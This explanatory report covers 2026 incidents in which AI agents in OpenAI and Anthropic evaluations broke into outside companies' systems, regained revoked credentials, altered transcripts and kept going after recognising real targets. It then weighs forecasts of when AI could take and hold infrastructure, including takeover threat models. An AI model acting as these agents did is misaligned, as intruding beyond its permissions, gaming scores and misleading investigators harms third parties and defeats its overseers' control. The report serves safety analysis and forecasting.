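The agents held this access for about two days. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, one agent thought the resulting error meant the server was overloaded and decided to wait. But the main coordinators had stopped running the day before, so the revocation was a poor test of whether the whole group could have kept its access.

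Agents came closer to holding infrastructure inside OpenAI. The rebuilt repository went online on 6 July, and about two days later agents were using it to reach the internet again. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain the administrator access those agents had obtained.

The events of 19 July also show that agents can extend their access after an alert. OpenAI received the alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool, and gained full control of a machine underlying the repository. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

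The agents kept coming back because OpenAI kept launching them. Neither investigation reports an agent starting a copy of itself, so the reproduction number was effectively zero. There is also no evidence that the agents operated independently for long, since neither report describes a model running outside OpenAI's computers, agents paying for their own computing power, or any activity that continued after OpenAI shut the models down.

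OpenAI had some trouble accounting for its own models. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, but they found and stopped another version six days later, on 29 July. OpenAI had launched this version itself, and nothing suggests that it was hiding. A model that conceals its activity could take much longer to find.

| Part of the threshold | Evidence that agents met it | Evidence that they did not |
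|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | They chose to attack a company outside the test | Their final aim was mostly to pass the test |
| Concealment | 11.5 days from internet access to the alert that ended the tests | Little effort to hide from people; staff had seen earlier signs |
| Taking infrastructure | Administrator access at two companies | None |
| Holding infrastructure | They regained access to OpenAI's repository after a rebuild | Eviction from Hugging Face in about two days; no copies outside OpenAI |

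The incident therefore does not meet the combined threshold, most clearly the requirement of holding infrastructure. It also does not meet the 2026 definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside anyone's control for days, but OpenAI regained control by stopping the tests and rebuilding part of its systems, which was expensive but not extremely costly.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

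The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
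- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The fourth case came earlier, in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, because its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. The full search covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. Dividing four cases by 481 million would give a misleading failure rate, because in most of those runs the model presumably had no way to reach a real system.

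These cases went unnoticed for much longer than OpenAI's, by about seven months for the January case and three for the earliest of the others. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed either. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and it does not attribute the delay to any attempt by the models to hide.

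The evidence for self-direction is weaker than in OpenAI's case, because the models were instructed to break into something and were not told where they could look. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The later view fits the facts better, because the false statement about internet access explains why the models started but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

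A related incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not involve that false statement. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave agents access to the open internet, with some safety filters disabled. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unapproved action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. The actions targeted real people and organisations but were unsuccessful. Because one attempt could include several instances, these figures do not show that 16% of attempts involved unapproved action.

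### Four types of incident

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut divides such incidents into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In the ordinary sense of these terms, an AI system breaks in when it enters someone else's systems without permission, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of its environment. Full escape would mean running somewhere its developer cannot switch it off. Insider infiltration would mean gaining unapproved control inside the developer's systems.

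| Incident | Breaking in | Breaking out | Full escape | Insider infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, briefly |
| Anthropic's four cases | Yes | No, the environment was already open | No | No |
| AISI's tests, July | Attempted | No, AISI had granted internet access | No | No |

The types can occur in any combination (Anthropic's models, for example, broke in without breaking out), so they do not form a scale of severity. Full escape and lasting insider infiltration are the types that matter for the combined threshold, because both involve holding infrastructure. No case in the table includes full escape, and only OpenAI's includes any infiltration.

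### How close it came to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave the most alarming assessment by anyone with direct access to the evidence. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that the attack seemed "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was measuring how far AI misbehaviour had progressed towards takeover, not estimating the probability of one. Her starting point was the misbehaviour publicly known six months earlier, typically a single agent editing a test so that it would pass.

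Her comparison is mainly about propensity. In July, over a thousand agents worked together, pursued plans that outlasted individual runs and tried to hide what they had done. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring and gain more control as staff handed over more of the work. Eventually, governments and armed forces might depend on systems that the group controlled.

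Nobody has defined the scale on which a takeover would be 100%, so the figure can't be checked. The argument depends more on whether the missing parts would be easy to add. Cotra acknowledges that the agents were "not trying very hard to be sneaky", but thinks they could easily have been sneaky if they had wanted to fool people instead of a scorer. The falsified transcripts partly support her, because the same technique altered what investigators read. But the agents also explained their plans in their chains of thought, and the incident doesn't show that they could have hidden those plans throughout a long operation.

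OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. In its preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell over 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also found that an automatic reviewer available to its customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

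A 100-fold reduction is substantial, but its effect on a group is hard to predict. Applied directly to the 700 attackers, it would leave seven, who might never find one another among tens of thousands of agents. But a single agent found the credentials that made it possible to reach Hugging Face, and hundreds of others then used what it shared.

OpenAI's own account of the incident makes "rare" less convincing. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, in training tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had rewarded some of it. Companies will also keep testing models with reduced safeguards, because they need to know what the models can do.

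Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* concluded that both companies' models seemed focused on their assigned tests rather than independent goals. A reader of Cotra's post also questioned the term "rogue agency", suggesting that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information had become a useful way to do so.

This probably describes the motive correctly, but a narrow motive can still produce dangerous behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, most or all of which it could game for a higher score. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack internal and outside systems. The company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. Score gaming usually ends with the test, which may partly explain why the July agents left so little evidence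 of trying to keep what they took.

### Limits of the investigation

METR and Redwood's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, rather than the two days OpenAI had planned. The extra time changed the findings considerably. The investigators began with about 285 selected transcripts and ended with about 1,300. According to Cotra, they found the attempts to manipulate records on their second-to-last day.

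OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of the company's response. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

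The cut-off date is a serious limitation for anyone applying the combined threshold. Agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, six days after the period ended, so the public account of that day comes from OpenAI alone. By then, their access could also have let them delete or edit old messages before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. METR thinks significant tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

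The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the evidence. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's code change was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

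The team also could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so it could not repeat the test with tasks that could be completed, or without a score, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. An outside review of Anthropic's cases may be able to run such tests. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would receive all the transcripts and be able to query the relevant models.

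## Estimating when the threshold will be crossed

The agents in the July 2026 incident broke into other companies' systems and went unnoticed for days, but they did not keep what they took. Forecasts of when an AI system will be able to keep what it takes often seem to conflict because they are about different events.

### What "when" can mean

At least four dates could count as the crossing, and each needs different evidence.

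| Date | What would establish it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists in a laboratory | A model passes a realistic test of the whole combination, including attempts to remove it | Models have passed tests of parts of it, mostly on easy targets |
| It exists in an open-weight model | A model that anyone can download passes the same test | Open-weight models have copied themselves between deliberately weak servers |
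| A system uses it | A self-directed system tries to take and keep infrastructure outside a test | The July agents took infrastructure, with little sign of trying to keep it |
| It succeeds against real defenders | A system stays in place despite a competent effort to remove it | No known case |

The dates could come in a different order. Most of the July agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a system could use the full capability before any open-weight model had it. The capability could also exist for a long time before any system used it. If the chance of use were 5% a month, the median wait would be about 13.5 months. If companies ran many more agents and the chance rose to 20% a month, the median wait would be about three months.

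People may also learn of a crossing long after it happens. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 break-in, which the model had apparently made no effort to hide. Late discovery is a particular problem for forecasting platforms, which score predictions on events that somebody can verify. A question about whether an AI system would secretly control a data centre by the end of 2027 would resolve as "no" if nobody had discovered the control.

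### Extrapolating replication rates

The most direct method is to collect the scores of successive models on one test, convert them to a scale on which progress might follow a straight line, and extend the line to the score that matters. Success rates can't rise in a straight line for long because they can't exceed 100%. Forecasters therefore often use log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the success rate. A 50% rate has log-odds of 0, and a 99% rate has log-odds of about 4.6.

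Palisade's replication experiment provides three data points for Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Each model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an open-weight model.

| Model | Release | Working copies | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | −2.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | −1.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | +1.4 |

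The log-odds rose by about 0.2 a month over the first interval and 1.0 a month over the second. Claude models would reach 99% in June 2027 at the slower rate, or in September 2026 at the average rate over all nine months. At the faster rate, they would have reached it in May 2026. Three data points are therefore too few to determine when they will reach 99%, even on a test with no defenders.

The change in speed probably isn't due to chance. With so few runs, the earlier slope could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.5, but the later one would still be at least 0.6. A better explanation is that one step had been holding the models back, and removing the last bottleneck can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. The three models' success at copying the weights to the target rose fairly steadily, by 0.5 to 0.6 a month in log-odds. But Opus 4.5 usually failed at the later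 step of getting the installed model to answer, while Opus 4.6 usually succeeded.

OpenAI's models show even more clearly that a capability can appear without an earlier trend for forecasters to extend. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 132 combined runs. GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in a third of its runs.

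### Extrapolating time horizons

Forecasters can treat METR's time horizon in the same way. If H is the present horizon, T the horizon that a takeover would need, and D the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂(T/H).

Recent models have a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. Suppose that taking and holding infrastructure would need a horizon of four working weeks, or 160 hours, which is two doublings away. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI systems would reach 160 hours in about seven months, around the middle of 2027. At the older rate of one every seven months, they would reach it in early 2028.

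The estimated date depends heavily on assumptions that have little to do with the trend. The table shows how much some of them would move the date, given a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Change in assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Present horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3 | About 4 months earlier or later |
| Human times allow for failed attempts, which raises horizons by 28–47% | 1 to 2 months earlier |
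| The system needs 80% reliability, assuming an 80% horizon a quarter as long | About 7 months later |
| The system needs a horizon of a working year, or 2,000 hours | About 13 months later |
| Horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on benchmarks | About 18 months later |

The range in the second row comes from ErnestScribbler, who could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. That bias could make the doubling time itself wrong. The factor of 33 comes from Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data. He adds that this gap is widening, because horizons on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay would be longer than 18 months.

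METR's revisions have also moved the trend. METR reported that when it changed its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Over five doublings, the new doubling time would bring a forecast forward by nearly six months, although no AI system had changed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That correction alone would delay a forecast by about a month.

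METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the result for Opus 4.6 was, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. But more precise measurements would not solve the main problem, which is that nobody knows what time horizon an agent would need to cross the combined threshold. A longer horizon would help an agent with every stage of a takeover, but it is not evidence that the agent would attempt one or that its overseers would miss it.

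### Following the lag behind a leading model

A third method estimates when other models will be able to do something a leading model can already do. The forecaster takes the date the first model passed a test and adds the time similar models have taken to catch up in the past.

Anthropic's projection of October 2026 uses GLM-5.2 as its benchmark, the only open-weight model that completed every step in the company's replication trials. According to Nolan, the researchers tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved and estimated when one would match GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman estimate that this will happen at the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small models that spread by copying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

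The projection covers a short period, so it is less sensitive to the assumed rate than most forecasts. If small models improved at half the historical rate, they would take about 160 days instead of 80 to match GLM-5.2, reaching that level in late March 2027. No public result appears to have confirmed or refuted the projection by early December 2026.

However, the projection gives a date for only a modest capability. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 could install an AI system on machines that require no login, after somebody had told it to spread. Kurtzer, the study's sharpest critic, accused Anthropic of "confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities". This criticism is too harsh, because the projection states its condition, but matching GLM-5.2 would not show that a small model could direct itself, hide or resist removal.

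The same method can estimate when open-weight models in general match a closed model's abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on an index of general capability. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November with a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Several other major open-weight models were between 71 and 175 days behind when they were released.

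Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber capability from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. This figure is probably more relevant to the combined threshold than the general lag, since getting into machines is part of the requirement.

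Palisade's data allow a rough check. In its May 2026 paper, the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of runs, and Opus 4.5, released the previous November, did so in 16%. Open-weight models were therefore at most about six months behind on this task, although the Qwen model could hand the copying to a second agent and Opus could not. If open-weight models trail Opus 4.6 by six or seven months, they would match its 81% in August or September 2026.

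Lags between public models leave out the time a company has a model before releasing it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company had a capability for four months before releasing it, and open-weight models gained it six months after the release, the full lag would be ten months. The company could use that time to warn defenders, provided it had recognised the capability.

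A model with the right score may also be too large to spread. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One thought that self-replication was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. Nolan reports estimates that some leading models have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 5 terabytes, about 42 times as much as the copy of Qwen3.5-122B that Palisade's agents moved. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the smaller model would take 16 minutes to transfer and the larger one 11 hours.

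This objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones such as Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only a single data-centre chip. Small models are also improving without getting larger. Qwen3.6-35B gained full access to Palisade's target more than twice as often as its predecessor of the same size.

### Combining the components

Every forecast so far gives a date for only part of the threshold. The threshold requires self-direction, concealment and the ability to take and hold infrastructure all at once, so it cannot be crossed before the last of these is in place. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each component by a given year and then combine these probabilities.

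Suppose each of the three components has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If their arrival dates are independent, the chance that all three arrive by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they always arrive together, the chance is 50%. The table continues the example with invented figures for later years.

| By the end of | Each component | All three, if independent | All three, if they move together |
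|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2028 | 70% | 34% | 70% |
| 2029 | 80% | 51% | 80% |
| 2030 | 90% | 73% | 90% |

The same estimates for the components give a median date of 2027 or 2029, depending only on how closely the components are linked. General improvements in AI would probably advance all three abilities, so independence is a poor assumption. After the summer's incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, the Institute for Security and Technology asked whether the leading companies had crossed a shared capability threshold. The timing of the disclosures makes the link look closer than it was. Anthropic found its cases in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest had happened six months before OpenAI's.

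The components could also be negatively correlated. The same progress that helps an AI system break into machines may help defenders detect it, which would make concealment harder. The probability that all three components arrive by the end of 2027 could then be below 12.5%, and in the extreme case zero.

Conditional estimates avoid some of this difficulty because the forecaster estimates each component assuming the earlier ones hold, which accounts for the links between them. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that AI systems can take and hold infrastructure by a certain year, an 80% chance that they can also stay concealed if so, and a 90% chance that at least one is self-directed if both are true. Multiplying these gives a 36% chance that all three conditions are met. However, people find conditional questions harder to answer than questions about one component at a time.

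The method can also produce too low an estimate if a forecaster divides a takeover into many steps. Ten independent conditions that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being met, but a system could skip some of the steps or find another way around them. The estimate can be too high if the forecaster counts components that exist only in separate systems. One model might be good at hiding and another at replication, but the threshold is crossed only when one system, or a group of systems working together, has all three components.

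### What experts have forecast

Experts can weigh evidence that doesn't fit into any of these calculations. Researchers usually define an event, ask experts for its probability by a certain date, and record the conditions. Public forecasts often omit one of these parts, and news reports may omit another.

The most prominent recent forecast came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an individual trying to stop the US military. Such a takeover goes far beyond the combined threshold,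 which a system could cross while controlling a few thousand machines.

Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so he apparently expects the risk to rise if the companies do not act.

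Christiano also gave a higher figure for a different event in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He estimated a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This estimate concerns capability and doesn't address whether the system would try. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. If they did, the conditions attached to his higher figures would no longer hold, so three uneventful years would not prove him wrong.

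Ajeya Cotra's estimate is closer to the combined threshold. In her August post on the Hugging Face attack, she wrote that leading agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", meaning a covert, persistent deployment inside an AI company. The six months run until around the end of February 2027. Her estimate covers only the first stage of the path to takeover that she described, though some readers took it as a prediction of takeover within six months.

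Her starting point was far from that. In its assessment of early 2026, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies could not hide a sizable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. Testing her estimate would require both an investigation and a removal effort, because a small deployment that nobody looked for would not show that agents had gained these abilities.

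The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone in AI research instead. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development much. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a company would probably have given its AI systems wide access and have fewer people who understood the systems' work, which would make a covert deployment easier to start.

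| Forecast | Event | Probability and date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Small open-weight models match GLM-5.2 at replication | End of 2026 | They improve at their historical rate |
| Cotra, August 2026 | Agents can set up a covert, persistent deployment inside an AI company | "Likely" by about February 2027 | Rapid progress continues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
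| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% within a year | None reported |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Near 50% within three years | Companies fail to take proactive steps |

Sceptics have mostly disputed these forecasts without offering dates of their own. Naam objects that forecasters rely on benchmarks that exaggerate what AI does in real work. The experts quoted by Live Science were more worried about people using AI for attacks than about AI systems spreading by themselves. If they are right, self-copying agents launched by people might become a serious problem well before any AI system crosses the combined threshold, which requires the AI to be self-directed.

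Large surveys cover a broader range of opinion but help even less with timing. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, but the question set no date. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton warned at the Toronto lectures that superintelligence was closer than expected, but he gave no date either.

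### How earlier forecasts have fared

In an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's ASL-4 risk level could arrive between 2025 and 2028. For autonomy, he said this level would mean models were close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild. Two years later, Opus 4.6 could install a working AI system on most of the weak servers it attacked, so the replication part looks reasonable. Nobody has shown a model surviving in the wild. The forecast has not failed, because his period runs to the end of 2028 and he said only "close to".

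The AI Security Institute was also broadly right to say in 2025 that replication might soon emerge, since Palisade demonstrated the whole sequence on weak targets about a year later. Some writers imagined uncontrolled replication beginning in mid-2026, which appears to have been too early. No population of uncontrolled, replicating AIs is known, although a well-concealed one would go undetected.

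Forecasts of general capability have tended to be too cautious. Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By November, recent models had reached about a working week, close to her 80th percentile. The measurements are imprecise enough that the true horizon could still be below her median.

The accuracy of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, depends on what is measured. Naam calculates that its projected horizons are more than 100 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google. But Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true, because AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks well. A forecaster could therefore cite the scenario as evidence that predictions run too fast or too slow.

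Even informed forecasters change their minds quickly. In August, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of the project's forecasters expected one in 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Such forecasts can move by a year in three months, so the date for installing safeguards should not depend on them.

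A year without a takeover will not settle these disagreements. Suppose an observer is equally confident in two estimates of the chance of takeover in the next year, 10% and 1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the observer's confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 48%. Forecasts of intermediate steps, such as Anthropic's and Cotra's, are more useful because they could turn out clearly wrong within months.

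### What would move an estimate

Several findings would justify changing an estimate, but most of them would affect only one of the four dates directly.

| Finding | Date it would mainly affect | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A model stays on machines for weeks while a skilled security team tries to remove it | Capability in a laboratory | Earlier |
| A small open-weight model completes the replication test, and its copies can copy themselves in turn | Capability in an open-weight model | Earlier |
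| Small models still cannot link the steps by mid-2027 | Capability in an open-weight model | Later |
| Agents try to keep unauthorised access after their task has ended | Use | Earlier |
| Companies slow development or sharply restrict what agents can reach | Capability in a laboratory, and use | Later |
| Security teams keep finding and removing copies within days, even after the copies adapt | Success against real defenders | Later |
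| Cloud providers begin monitoring for unauthorised AI systems | Success against real defenders | Later |

How much a finding changes the estimate should depend on how much likelier the finding is if the threshold is near than if it is far away. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a crossing within a year, or odds of 1 to 4. If a copy then survives a serious removal effort, and that might be four times as likely when the threshold is near, the odds would become even and the estimate would rise to 50%. Another success against a server with no defences would hardly change the estimate, because such successes are now expected whether the threshold is near or far.

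Faster AI research would shorten every estimate that assumes a constant rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI currently speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If that continued, progress that used to take twelve months would take about seven. Forecasts that extrapolate a recent trend may already include much of this speed-up, so applying the full correction to them could count it twice.

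Measurement may not keep pace with capabilities. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once models pass nearly every task in a test, further progress no longer changes their scores, so a forecaster relying on those scores may see no improvement while capabilities are still rising.
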